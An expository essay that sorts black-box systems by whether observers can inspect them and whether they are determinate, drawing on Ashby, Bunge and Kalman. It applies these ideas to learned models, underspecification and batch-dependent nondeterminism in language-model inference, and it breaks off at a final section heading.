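# Black boxes sorted by observability and determinateness, and where machine learning models fit

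## What a black box is, and the two questions that sort them

A black box is a system that people study through its inputs and outputs, without using any account of what happens in between. It may be an electrical circuit, an animal, a computer program or a government office. A casing may hide the parts, an owner may keep the design secret, or the parts may be visible but too numerous to follow. Often the person using the system has no need to look inside. In every case, people act on the system, record its response, and use the record to predict the next one.

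People who complain about artificial intelligence often use "black box" for very different things, such as a lender's secret credit formula and a chatbot that gives two answers to the same question on different days. Anyone who obtained the formula could calculate every score by hand, but someone with a copy of all of the chatbot's parameters still could not tell which of the two answers would come next.

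Two questions pull such cases apart. One concerns observability, which means how far a given observer can inspect a system's inside or work it out from the outside. The other is whether the same input, arriving in the same state, always produces the same output. (A system's state is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next.)

### From the sealed box to the black-box theory

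The idea of a black box predates the name. In 1921 the engineer Franz Breisig described electrical networks with two pairs of terminals by their voltage equations alone. The name came from wartime radar work. Engineers at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases, and the historian Peter Galison traces the term's popularity to these cases. Meanwhile, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the same institute, was designing a device to forecast the path of an enemy aircraft, and came to treat the pilot as a mechanism whose next movements could be predicted statistically from past ones. In 1944 the psychologist Edwin Boring similarly described the brain in a letter to Wiener as a mysterious box with knobs on it.

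Wiener later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In January 1951 he visited the Burden Neurological Institute in England and talked about "the problem of the black box": how to feed an input to a box of unknown contents, observe the output, and deduce a machine that would perform equally well. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, noted the conversation in his journal.

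Five years later, Ashby gave the problem its own chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An engineer must deduce as much as possible about the contents of a sealed box. The engineer may apply any voltages or shocks to its input terminals and observe whatever happens at its output terminals. Ashby says the problem sometimes arose literally, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. A clinician testing the speech of a patient with brain damage faces much the same problem, as does a child learning which movement of a door handle releases the latch.

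Ashby's procedure assumes nothing about the box's contents. The chapter illustrates this with a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the experimenter does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles a second. At 11.19 the experimenter pushes a switch marked K, and the note rises to 480. A minute later the experimenter accidentally presses a button marked "!", and the box becomes 20 degrees hotter. Ashby calls such a timed list of inputs and outputs a protocol, and holds that everything an observer can learn from the box comes from rearranging the protocol. The experimenter must first choose which inputs to try and which outputs to record, because any real object has indefinitely many of both.

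Later writers in this tradition did not allow observers to open the box. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) gives the classical definition of a black box as a system that observers can access only from the outside. They may form hypotheses about the inside and test them by further observation.

The philosopher Mario Bunge extended the idea from objects to theories. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), a paper on law and artificial intelligence, quotes his 1963 description of a black box as "a fiction representing a set of concrete systems". Bunge pictured a scientific theory as a box with dials on the outside. The dials stand for external variables, such as the motion of a visible body, its temperature, or a difference in electrical potential. Pieces inside the box stand for internal variables, such as atomic weight or elastic strain, which the theorist assumes to explain the readings.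 A black-box theory has only the dials. For example, thermodynamics relates heat, pressure and volume without mentioning atoms, and stimulus-response psychology relates what happens to an animal to what it does without mentioning a will. Bunge notes that people praise such theories for being general and for avoiding entities that some find dubious.

On Bunge's account, the inside of a black box is missing because the theorist has left it out. Thermodynamics can leave out atoms, for example, though a physicist who uses it does not doubt that they exist. Likewise, a clock with a glass back is a black box to anyone who sets the hands and reads the time while ignoring the gears. The classical cybernetic definition excludes this clock because its gears are visible. Bunge's wider sense is more useful for sorting black boxes because it leaves open how much of the inside an observer who looked would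 see.

It also removes the suggestion that a black box must be a defect. Denis and Martin point out in *Opening the Pandora's (Black) Box of AI Made in Europe* that software engineers use black boxes on purpose, because programs are quicker to write and easier to maintain when people can call a component without reading its code. The sociologist Bruno Latour uses "blackboxing" in another sense, for the way a device's success makes people stop noticing its inner workings.

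### What a learned model is

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand. *Interprétabilité et explicabilité pour l'apprentissage machine* (Denis and Varenne, 2019) compares these two ways of making a program. An engineer who wants to know how fast water will flow in a channel can turn the equations of fluid motion into a program, using measurements only to specify the particular case and check the result. Or the engineer can use a fitting procedure to produce the program from a database of past flows, in which case data are used to build the program as well as to test it.

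The smallest examples need only two weights. Boon (2020), in *How scientists are brought back into science*, takes one from a textbook by Ethem Alpaydin: predicting the price of a used car from past sales. Let *x* be some attribute of the car and *y* its price. The model is the line

*y* = *w*₁*x* + *w*₀

and the machine's job is to find *w*₁ and *w*₀. If *x* is the distance driven in kilometres, and the fitting ends with *w*₁ = −0.1 and *w*₀ = 20,000 (figures invented for illustration), then a car that has gone 60,000 kilometres gets a predicted price of 14,000.

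Training is the search for those values. The procedure can begin with arbitrary weights. It predicts a price for every car in the records, compares each prediction with the price actually paid, and combines the errors into one figure, commonly the sum of their squares. Then it shifts each weight a little in the direction that makes this figure smaller, and starts again. When further shifts bring no improvement, training stops. (For a straight line there is a formula that gives the best weights at once, but the step-by-step search also works for models that have no such formula.)

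A neural network is a learned model with many more weights. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed operation to the sum and passes the result on. Training follows the loop just described, using an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate, for each weight, how a slight change would affect the total error.

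Denis (2022), in *Esquisses philosophiques autour de la compréhension de phénomènes complexes*, describes how one such network is built to tell from a photograph of a face whether a patient is at risk of diabetes. Doctors first examine patients so that each photograph can be labelled "risk" or "no risk". A specialist prepares the images and chooses how many units and layers the network will have, partly by trial and experience. Training then sets the weights. The trained network may do very well on the photographs it was fitted to and badly on new ones, so the makers test it on images they kept out of training. Denis adds an important difference from conventional software, whose outputs a tester who cannot see inside the program can at least compare with a written specification of what it should do. Nobody wrote a specification for what a face at risk of diabetes looks like, so the tester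 has only the labelled examples to compare against.

Running a model means giving it a new input and calculating the output with the weights learned in training, which do not change during the run. Denis and Varenne (2022), in *Interprétabilité et explicabilité de phénomènes prédits par de l'apprentissage machine*, give the example of predicting the height of a river in flood, where setting the parameters can take a great deal of computation but each prediction afterwards takes far less.

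A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.2, and small amounts to thousands of others. A separate and much simpler part of the program then picks one. It could always take the most probable option, but it usually draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, so "floor" comes up about one time in five. The program adds the choice to the text and repeats the calculation. Because each choice affects all later probabilities, one different draw early on can lead to a very different reply to the same question.

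### Two questions, four kinds

Writers on machine learning nearly always sort models on a single scale. In the usual version, given in *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (2024), white boxes, such as linear regressions and decision trees, are open to detailed analysis. Black boxes, such as deep neural networks, support vector machines (an older method of sorting items into classes) and large language models, are either concealed or too complex to analyse. Grey boxes combine the two. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes a similar scale that the philosopher Hanson applied to whole theories. A theory starts as a black box, turns grey as some of its structure becomes discernible, and ends as a glass box.

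The phrase "concealed or too complex" is ambiguous because it joins two different conditions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin separates them, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes up her distinction. A model can be opaque to everyone because it is complex, or only to people without access because it is proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is proprietary, though its documentation indicates that it is not especially complicated. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods, avoids the ambiguity by reserving the term "black box" for models that an investigator can only query, though it notes that people call neural networks black boxes because nobody completely understands them.

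Even with that repair, everything so far concerns what an observer can see or understand, not whether the system gives the same output each time it receives the same input. A trained support vector machine always gives the same photograph the same label, while a language model that samples may answer the same question differently each time, yet both count as "black" on the usual scale. An investigator needs to know which kind of system they are testing, because a single trial establishes how the support vector machine labels that photograph but shows very little about how the language model will answer that question.

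Ashby drew both distinctions in 1956. In his chapter on the black box, he asks whether a protocol shows each state and input leading to exactly one next state, and some pages later he discusses a box whose observer cannot see all the dials. The table below combines the two distinctions, though the four-way layout and the examples are not Ashby's. "Readable" means that the observer in question can inspect it directly, whether or not they understand what is there, and "hidden" means that they cannot. "Determinate" means that each state and input allow exactly one next state and output. In an "indeterminate" system, the same state and input can give different outputs under the chosen description.

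| | Determinate | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | A clock with a glass back; a published decision tree | A radioactive source with a counter; an open-weight language model that samples |
| **Hidden** | A sealed circuit; a proprietary scoring formula | A market; a commercial chatbot |

The owner of the glass-backed clock can watch the gears, and their present position and the tension left in the spring determine where the hands will be in a minute. A decision tree is similarly open. It is a branching series of questions, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds a certain figure, that ends in a verdict. The questions and figures are chosen in training, based on past cases. Once a lender publishes the tree, an applicant can follow the branches, and the same answers always lead to the same verdict.

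Ashby's engineer and the defendant with a COMPAS score share a different difficulty because they can't see how the system works. The engineer's circuit responds in a fixed way to a given voltage, but a casing hides it. COMPAS uses a fixed formula that turns the same answers into the same score, but a company keeps the formula secret as its property.

With the radioactive source, opening the box does not help. A physicist may know the isotope, the quantity and every component of the counter. From this the physicist can calculate the average number of clicks per minute very well, and cannot calculate when the next click will come. An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone with a large enough computer can download it and read each number. Reading them gives the probabilities for the next piece of text, but not the draw. (The description here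 leaves out the inner workings of the random-number generator, and a fuller description might put the model in another cell.)

Markets are both hard to observe and indeterminate. No observer sees all the traders' plans, budgets and private information, and similar news in apparently similar conditions can raise a price on one day and lower it on another. A complete record of every trader might make the price movements determinate, but nobody has one, so the table classifies markets by the descriptions people do have.

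The commercial chatbot is hidden simply because the company keeps the weights on its own machines and sends back only text, which it has usually sampled. An undated University of Exeter press release, *Scientists increasingly depend on 'black-box' tools they cannot control or fully understand*, describes a study of ecology and conservation led by Ivan Jarić of the University of Paris-Saclay. According to the study, researchers often have little or no access to a language model's training data or algorithms, and little chance to test the system directly. It reports the same problem with some wildlife trackers, which supply processed positions but withhold the raw measurements. If the maker's processing follows fixed rules, such a tracker belongs with the sealed circuit, because the same raw signal would always give the same position.

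Observability depends on the observer as much as on the system. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that machine learning services are black boxes to their users only because access is restricted, and that they are white boxes to developers, who can inspect every internal value. This is right about access, but too generous if "white" means understood. A company's engineers can read the internals of a chatbot that are hidden from its customers, so for them it belongs in the same cell as the open-weight model.

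## Whether the same input always gives the same output

Ashby gave determinateness an exact definition by writing a machine down as a table of changes.

### Determinate and Markovian machines

Such a table lists every state the machine can be in and, below each, the state that comes next. Ashby calls it a transformation. One of his examples has five states:

| State now | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
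| **Next state** | D | A | E | D | D |

A machine that starts at C moves to E, then to D, and stays at D. One that starts at B reaches D by way of A. The table is single-valued, meaning that each state has exactly one successor. It is also closed, meaning that every successor is one of the five states listed. Ashby defines a determinate machine as one that behaves like a closed single-valued transformation. A machine with inputs needs a separate table for each input, and flipping a switch on it changes which table applies.

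The definition concerns behaviour, not materials. Ashby's examples include heavy beads joined by springs inside an iron frame, which follow the same path every time someone pulls them to the same position and lets go. Another is a bacterial culture that doubles every hour, though he adds that it becomes somewhat indeterminate if the organism grows capriciously. The definition does not require each state to have only one possible predecessor. In the table above, D follows A, D and E, so a person who finds the machine at D knows what comes next but cannot tell which of the three states came before.

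Ashby's more general kind of machine has probabilities in its table. He calls it Markovian, after the mathematician who first studied such sequences at length. He pictures an insect that lives around a shallow pool and is always on the bank, in the water or under a pebble:

| Position now | Next: bank | Next: water | Next: pebble |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank** | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| **Water** | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
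| **Pebble** | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 |

An observer gets these probabilities by watching the insect for a long time and counting its moves. Ashby allows that small events around the pool may determine every move, in which case the probabilities reflect how little the observer has recorded rather than pure chance.

A Markovian machine still follows a fixed law, because its probabilities must stay constant. If the insect went from bank to water three times in four during one long stretch and one time in three during the next, the table of probabilities would not describe it. But the observer can no longer predict a single path. The five-state machine gets from C to D in exactly two steps. A machine with an even chance of moving to its final state at each step also takes two steps on average, but half of all runs take one step and a few take ten or more.

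Determinate machines are the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. A machine can also be very nearly determinate, like Ashby's metronome, which has a 1 per cent chance of sticking each time it reaches the right-hand end of its swing. Someone who watched fifty swings to the right would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need to watch some 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault. Repeated trials can therefore prove that a system is indeterminate, if the same state and input give two different outputs, but any number of matching outputs only makes it more likely that the system is determinate.

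### Chance and chaos

A determinate system can still be hard to predict far ahead. For example, one rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops whatever is before the decimal point, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), then 0.4, then 0.8, then 0.6 again. Each number fully determines the next. But if a forecaster measures the starting number as 0.3 when it is really 0.300001, the error doubles at every step. After ten steps the forecast is 0.2 and the true value is 0.201024, which is close enough for most purposes. After nineteen steps the forecast is 0.4 and the true value is about 0.924, and from then on the forecast is no better than a guess. Measuring the starting number ten times as finely extends the useful forecast by only three or four steps.

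Mathematicians call a system chaotic when small differences in its state grow in this way. The doubling rule determines the next state exactly, but predicting the thirtieth is impractical. Nobody can say where Ashby's insect will go next, but the table implies that over a long period it will spend about 45 per cent of its time on the bank, 43 per cent in the water and 12 per cent under pebbles.

How long a forecast stays useful depends on the forecasting method as well as the system. Denis and Varenne cite work on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, a standard chaotic system in physics, in which a learned model gave useful forecasts for longer than solving the equations did. The equations were equally determinate under both methods, so the proper test of determinateness is to restore the same state, apply the same input and compare the results, rather than to measure how long forecasts stay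 useful. This test is easy for a simulation, because a computer can reload every digit of the state, but impossible for the weather. An experimenter who restores the state only approximately may mistake a determinate but chaotic system for a random one.

### A fixed function that nobody specified

Determinateness also differs from having a specification, which states the right output for each input. A calculator that always gives 5 for 2 + 2 is determinate, but it is wrong because everyone agrees what a calculator should do. As Denis noted, a learned model usually has no such standard, only labelled examples.

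Denis and Varenne also contrast learned models with models built from equations. An engineer who models a river with the laws of fluid motion commits to an account of what causes what, and other people can criticise it. A learned model comes with no claim that its inputs cause its outputs, even though statisticians call those inputs "explanatory variables". According to Denis and Varenne, this also makes it harder to check how somebody selected and prepared the data, because there is no causal account to judge those choices against.

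Examples alone may not be enough to identify the function. The used-car model described earlier predicted a price of 20,000 minus 0.1 for every kilometre driven. If every car in the records had covered exactly 15,000 kilometres a year, a model that ignored distance and subtracted 1,500 for each year of age would fit the records equally well, and would do equally well on similar cars held back for testing. But for a ten-year-old car that has gone only 20,000 kilometres, the first model predicts a price of 18,000 and the second predicts 5,000. Both models are determinate, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

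D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that training procedures can be underspecified in practice, meaning that they could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. Which model the procedure returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the random starting weights.

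Researchers already knew that models could fail in use by learning the wrong clue. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. Using the marks improves accuracy on such data, because they reflect a doctor's judgment that may not be visible in the image, so any two well-trained models should share the fault. Underspecification predicts instead that models trained in the same way will differ from one another on data unlike the test data.

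To distinguish the two, the team trained sets of models that differed only in choices such as the seed, confirmed that they scored alike on ordinary held-out data, and then gave them stress tests. Some tests compared performance across groups of people or kinds of case. Others changed the data in a specific way, such as by adding noise to images, or altered a single input and checked whether the output changed when it should not. The models' results differed from one another instead of all falling by the same amount. The team found this in every application it tried, covering computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, and gave a further example from medical genomics.

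A good test score measures a training procedure's average performance on familiar data, but it doesn't show which function the procedure has produced. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each behaviour that a use requires. They also report that steering a procedure towards better-behaved models need not lower its ordinary test score. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measured underspecification by training models to match on familiar data and differ elsewhere. The more such models a task allows, the less its data determine which function is learned. All but the simplest tasks were underspecified to some degree. A model may therefore do well even on unfamiliar data by luck.

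Different seeds may matter less in larger language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained models from different seeds and measured how far apart their probabilities were for each token (a word or part of a word). The models began alike because they all spread their probabilities almost evenly. They then converged sharply and diverged sharply. A slow reconvergence followed, which was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. The models agreed more on frequent words and grammatical words than on rare words and words that carry the content. These results are encouraging about average agreement, but D'Amour and colleagues' models also agreed on average, and two language models could still differ on rare words without changing the average much.

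Vague instructions raise the same issue after training. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models short programming tasks whose descriptions left out details, and drew several programs for each. On average, the programs disagreed more when the description allowed more than one reading. But for 50.3 to 73.0 per cent of the underspecified tasks from one collection, depending on the model and benchmark, ten programs in a row behaved indistinguishably. The models had settled on one reading that the description did not require. So consistent behaviour over ten runs is no evidence that the request was clear.

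### Fixed weights, varying arithmetic

With its weights fixed, a trained network is on paper as determinate as Ashby's five-state table, since multiplying and adding the same numbers should give the same result. Computers, however, usually store numbers in a format called floating point, which keeps a fixed count of significant digits and rounds after each step. This makes the order of addition matter:

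(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

In the second line, the computer starts with −10²⁰ + 1. The exact answer has twenty digits, but a common number format holds only about sixteen, so the computer loses the 1 when it rounds. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab give another example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They took four numbers ranging from 1 down to a ten-billionth, together with their negatives, so that the exact total was zero. Adding the eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all close to zero.

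Engineers had long known about this rounding, but it does not explain why a computer running the same program would add in a different order each time. Graphics processors divide work among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order, but the operations that language models use to produce text are normally written so that this does not affect the sum. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a graphics processor can multiply the same two large matrices a thousand times and get identical digits every time. The lab was objecting to the usual explanation, which was that the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) still attributes much of the variation to the scheduling of parallel work.

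The lab attributes the variation to how servers group requests. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch because this is faster, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Suppose each request needs a sum of 100 numbers. With 500 requests in the batch, the server can give every core whole sums to compute. With only a few requests, most cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum into five groups of 20, compute the groups on different cores and add the five subtotals. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits of the result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) accepts this explanation and notes that the calculation can be determinate for a given batch even though the user cannot choose the batch.

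Given the complete set of requests, the server always produces the same outputs. But a user sees only one of those requests, and on a busy server the output for it can vary with other people's requests. Ashby gave a similar example of a computer that reads random numbers from a tape. It is determinate to an observer who has a copy of the tape, but indeterminate to one who cannot inspect it. He concluded that asking whether a machine is "really" determinate makes no sense until someone states exactly what the observer can observe.

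Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight language model. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the program always took the most probable token instead of sampling. They entered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

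Rounding differences are far too small to change most token choices. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that they matter when two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, because a change in the last digits can then reverse their order, after which the texts diverge. *LLM-42* (2026) adds that the differences also pass from layer to layer and from one token to the next, so they have many chances to affect a near tie in a long answer.

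Variation in output can change the answer itself, not just harmless details such as the wording of a birthplace. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that a change in server load alone altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 per cent. This is enough to make a comparison between two models with similar scores unreliable. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which the number and type of graphics processors, and numerical precision, changed both the outputs and the accuracy of models that always took the most probable token. It also cites studies in which such numerical variation during training made finished models differ about as much as a new random seed would. Two laboratories that use the same data, program and seed may therefore produce models that compute different functions.

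### What repeatable answers cost

The lab fixed this by rewriting the operations so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the repaired software was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model on one graphics processor, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the repaired version, or 42 after the team improved one of the operations. The researchers said they had not put much effort into optimising the repaired version.

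Others soon reduced the overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the team behind SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, brought it down to about 34 per cent. The LLM-42 project generates text by the fast method, checks it, and redoes any part that fails. It does this only for requests that need repeatable answers, so the overhead is roughly proportional to how many users ask for them. *CoRun* (2026) leaves most operations unchanged and pads each batch to a fixed shape, which keeps the order of addition constant. On three large models, it handled between 15 and 324 per cent more work in a given time than making every operation independent of batch size.

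Xin and colleagues came closest to removing the slowdown. They noticed that many fast operations already add in a fixed order, and that the batch affects the result because the software chooses which version of an operation to run based on the batch's size. Their system, Detent, analyses the rules for that choice and fixes the fewest values needed to stop the batch from affecting the result. For one group of operations, Detent analysed 8,076 values and had to fix three. On two models, each running on four graphics processors, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software. The repeatable modes already built into such software took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

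The team also found that they couldn't tell from the source code which versions of an operation were interchangeable. Eighteen settings of one operation agreed to the last bit, while two settings of another disagreed on 31 of 32 outputs, and nothing in the code distinguished the two cases. Although the engineers could read every line, they still had to run the operations and compare the results, as they would with a sealed box.

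Repeatability also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and a training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more probable. The training program recalculates the probability of every token the model produced. Xin and colleagues found that, with standard software, the recalculated probability exactly matched the original for between 1.0 and 47.7 per cent of tokens. Mismatches can make training collapse. In their comparison, a run with the standard software collapsed, while one with Detent stayed stable. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse, but a statistical correction for the mismatch prevented it as effectively as exact agreement did.

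A computer normally generates its random draws from a seed, so using the same seed with the same probabilities gives the same draws. Xin and colleagues replayed sampled answers bit for bit in different batches this way. An open-weight model that samples can thus become determinate once the description includes the seed and the arithmetic is fixed. It remains indeterminate for a customer who has no access to the seed.

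*DiFR* (2025) points out that the lab's repair gives identical results only while the model, the software and the type of processor stay the same, and that companies often run one model on several kinds of processor. The paper also describes how other customers' requests can change an answer even without rounding errors. Some large models, called mixtures of experts, send each token to a few of many specialised parts of the network. If each part can accept only so many tokens at once, another customer's text may fill the part that a token would otherwise have used. Xin and colleagues did get repeatable answers from one such model, but their method assumes that each answer is mathematically a function of its own request. That assumption fails where customers compete for places in the network, so the same question could get different answers even with perfect arithmetic.

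## How much of the inside can be seen or inferred

When other customers' requests change an answer, an engineer at the company may be able to look up which requests they were. The customer sees only the answers and has to infer what happened from them.

Whether someone can look inside a black box depends mostly on practical matters, such as having a password or a contract, and looking inside doesn't guarantee understanding. How much can be inferred from outside depends on how the box works. The entire state of some sealed boxes can be inferred from their outputs, but in others part of the state never affects the outputs, so no amount of measuring will reveal it.

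### Recovering the state from the outputs

Steering an aircraft or running a chemical reactor requires knowing the system's present state, but instruments usually measure only part of it. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, the engineer Rudolf Kalman called a system completely observable if an observer can work out its exact state from a finite run of output measurements. He assumed that the observer already knows the rule by which the state changes and lacks only the state itself. He also considered only linear systems, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones.

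Suppose a box contains two numbers, *p* and *q*, and has one dial, which shows *p*. At each step the new *p* is the old *q*, and the new *q* is minus the old *p*. In matrix notation,

*A* = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] and *C* = [1, 0],

where *A* turns each state into the next and *C* picks out what the dial shows. If the box starts with *p* = 3 and *q* = 5, the dial reads 3, 5, −3, −5 and then repeats. The starting *p* appears in the first reading and the starting *q* in the next, so two readings recover the whole state even though *q* has no dial.

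If the rule instead halves *p* and doubles *q* at each step, the matrix *A* becomes diagonal, [[0.5, 0], [0, 2]], and *C* stays the same. A box that starts with *p* = 8 and *q* = 1 gives the readings 8, 4, 2, 1. So does a box that starts with *p* = 8 and *q* = 1,000, because *q* affects neither *p* nor the dial. Gilbert (1963) described such systems as having modes of behaviour that nobody can ascertain from the available outputs. These modes can be dangerous. After twenty steps, a *q* that started at 1 has grown past a million while the reading has fallen almost to zero, so an engineer watching the dial would think the box was settling down.

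A test that Kalman published distinguishes the two cases without trying any starting values. In today's usual notation, the engineer writes down *C*, *CA*, *CAA* and so on until there are as many rows as the state has variables. The system is completely observable exactly when no row is a weighted sum of the others, a condition called full rank. The box that swaps its numbers passes, with rows [1, 0] and [0, 1]. The box that halves and doubles has rows [1, 0] and [0.5, 0], so it fails because the first row is twice the second.

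Each row represents what one more reading adds to the observer's knowledge. Once a reading adds nothing new, no later reading will either, because the redundant reading is a weighted sum of earlier ones and the same weights apply at every later step. So an observer of a system with *n* variables learns nothing new after *n* successive readings.

A reading that combines several hidden variables may still be enough to work out each one. Suppose someone has two savings accounts, one paying 2 per cent a year and the other 10 per cent, and knows these rates but sees only the combined balance. It is £300 this year and £322 next year. At 2 per cent, the whole £300 would have grown to £306. The other £16 must be the extra 8 per cent on the better account, which therefore held £200. If both accounts had paid 5 per cent, the total would have been £315 however the money was divided, so the owner could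 not have worked out the split.

Passing the test may not help much in practice, though. With rates of 5 and 5.01 per cent, the accounts are observable, but a one-penny error in next year's balance would shift the estimated split by £100.

Kalman also showed how to automate the inference. The observer runs a copy of the system alongside the real one, starting from any guess, and corrects the copy whenever its output differs from the dial. If the swapping box starts with 3 and 5 and the copy starts with 0 and 0, the dial reads 3, so the observer changes the copy's *p* to 3. One step later, the box holds 5 and −3, and the copy holds 0 and −3. The dial now reads 5, so the observer changes the copy's *p* to 5, and the copy matches the box. From then on, the observer can read *q* from the copy.

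### When the rule is unknown too

Someone who finds an unfamiliar sealed box knows neither its state nor the rule it follows. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) asked how much of a linear system an experimenter can reconstruct by feeding it signals and recording its response.

One of his examples is a circuit in which a coil and a capacitor sit on parallel branches, each with a resistor. The coil stores magnetic flux and the capacitor stores charge, so the circuit has two state variables. If the designer matches the parts correctly, an applied voltage changes both stored amounts equally (in suitable units), while the current through the terminals depends only on the voltage and the difference between the two amounts. If the circuit starts at rest, that difference stays at zero. The current then follows the voltage exactly as it would in a plain resistor,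 so an experimenter at the terminals cannot detect the coil or the capacitor.

Kalman proved that measurements of a linear system starting from rest identify only the part that the inputs can affect and the outputs reveal. In another of his examples, only one of the four internal variables belongs to this part. The simplest machine consistent with the measurements would reproduce every response from rest with a single variable, but it would lack the other three.

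Even for that part, measurements don't determine which internal variables the system uses. Nobody could tell from a heater's inputs and outputs alone whether its controller stores temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Similarly, if an engineer swaps two units in the same layer of a neural network, together with all the weights leading into and out of them, the network computes the same function as before, so no outside experiment could show which unit was which.

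### Hidden dials and memory

A few years before Kalman's work, Ashby considered how a determinate machine appears to an observer who cannot see some of its variables. His argument covers both linear and nonlinear machines. He warned that the visible part "may develop remarkable, even miraculous, properties". He compared this to conjuring, which works because the audience cannot see all the variables that matter.

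A machine with two bits is enough to show the effect. Call the visible bit *x* and the hidden bit *h*. At each step the next *x* is the present *h*, and the next *h* is "not *x*", meaning 1 if *x* is 0 and 0 if *x* is 1. Starting from two zeros, the machine goes through four states and begins again:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***x* (visible)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ***h* (hidden)** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

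An observer who sees both bits can always predict the next pair, but one who sees only *x* gets the record 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. In this record, 0 and 1 are each followed by a 0 half the time and by a 1 half the time. If the observer takes the visible bit to be the whole state, the machine looks indeterminate, with the same table of probabilities as a fair coin.

The last two bits, however, are enough to predict the next one, which is always the opposite of the earlier of the two. After 0, 0 or 0, 1 the next bit is 1, and after 1, 1 or 1, 0 it is 0. The previous *x* determines the present *h*, so an observer who has recorded the previous *x* does not need to see *h*. This machine is the swapping box with "not" in place of the minus sign, and two readings are again enough. A fair coin would produce three identical results in a row a quarter of the time, but this record never does, so anyone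 who checked runs of three would soon suspect a hidden variable.

Ashby's general rule is that when hiding part of a determinate machine makes it unpredictable, the observer *may* be able to restore prediction by taking the machine's past into account. In an exercise, he adds that a system with *n* degrees of freedom generally requires at least *n* observations, which matches the number of readings in Kalman's test.

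The rule can fail in practice when the decisive event happened before the record began or was never recorded. For example, if the answers a customer receives depend on other people's requests, the customer could record every question and reply for a year and still be unable to predict the answers, because the other requests are not in the record.

Ashby also argues that whether a machine seems to have a memory depends on how much of it the observer can see. He describes a calculator that will print 1 or 2 depending on the magnetisation of a spot on a tape, which was determined ten minutes earlier when an operator either closed a switch or left it open. An observer who can see the tape can predict the result from the machine's present state without mentioning the past, but one who cannot see it must know what happened to the switch, and will insist that the machine has a memory. Ashby says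 the two are describing different machines, since the first means the calculator, switch and tape, and the second means only the calculator and switch.

Ashby gives a similar account of a friend's dog that cringes in a corner when a car passes. A visitor cannot explain the behaviour until the friend says that a car ran the dog over six months ago. People then say that the dog "has" a memory, as it might have a patch of black hair, and may start looking for the thing it has. Ashby instead thinks that an observer posits memory to make up for a part of the system they cannot see.

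His argument depends on the accident having left a trace in the dog's brain, since past events can stand in for a hidden state only if they changed it. But he denied that calling the trace a memory describes the dog alone, because an observer who could read the trace would predict the cringing without referring to the accident. This fits well with Kalman's definition of a state as the smallest record of the past that an observer needs to predict the future.

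Whether a chatbot appears to have memory depends on what the observer counts as its input. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so the surrounding program usually sends the model the entire conversation again each time the user writes. A user who counts only the latest message as the input will say that the chatbot remembers a name mentioned ten messages ago, while an engineer who sees the full input finds the name there and does not need to assume any memory.

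### How many machines fit the same record

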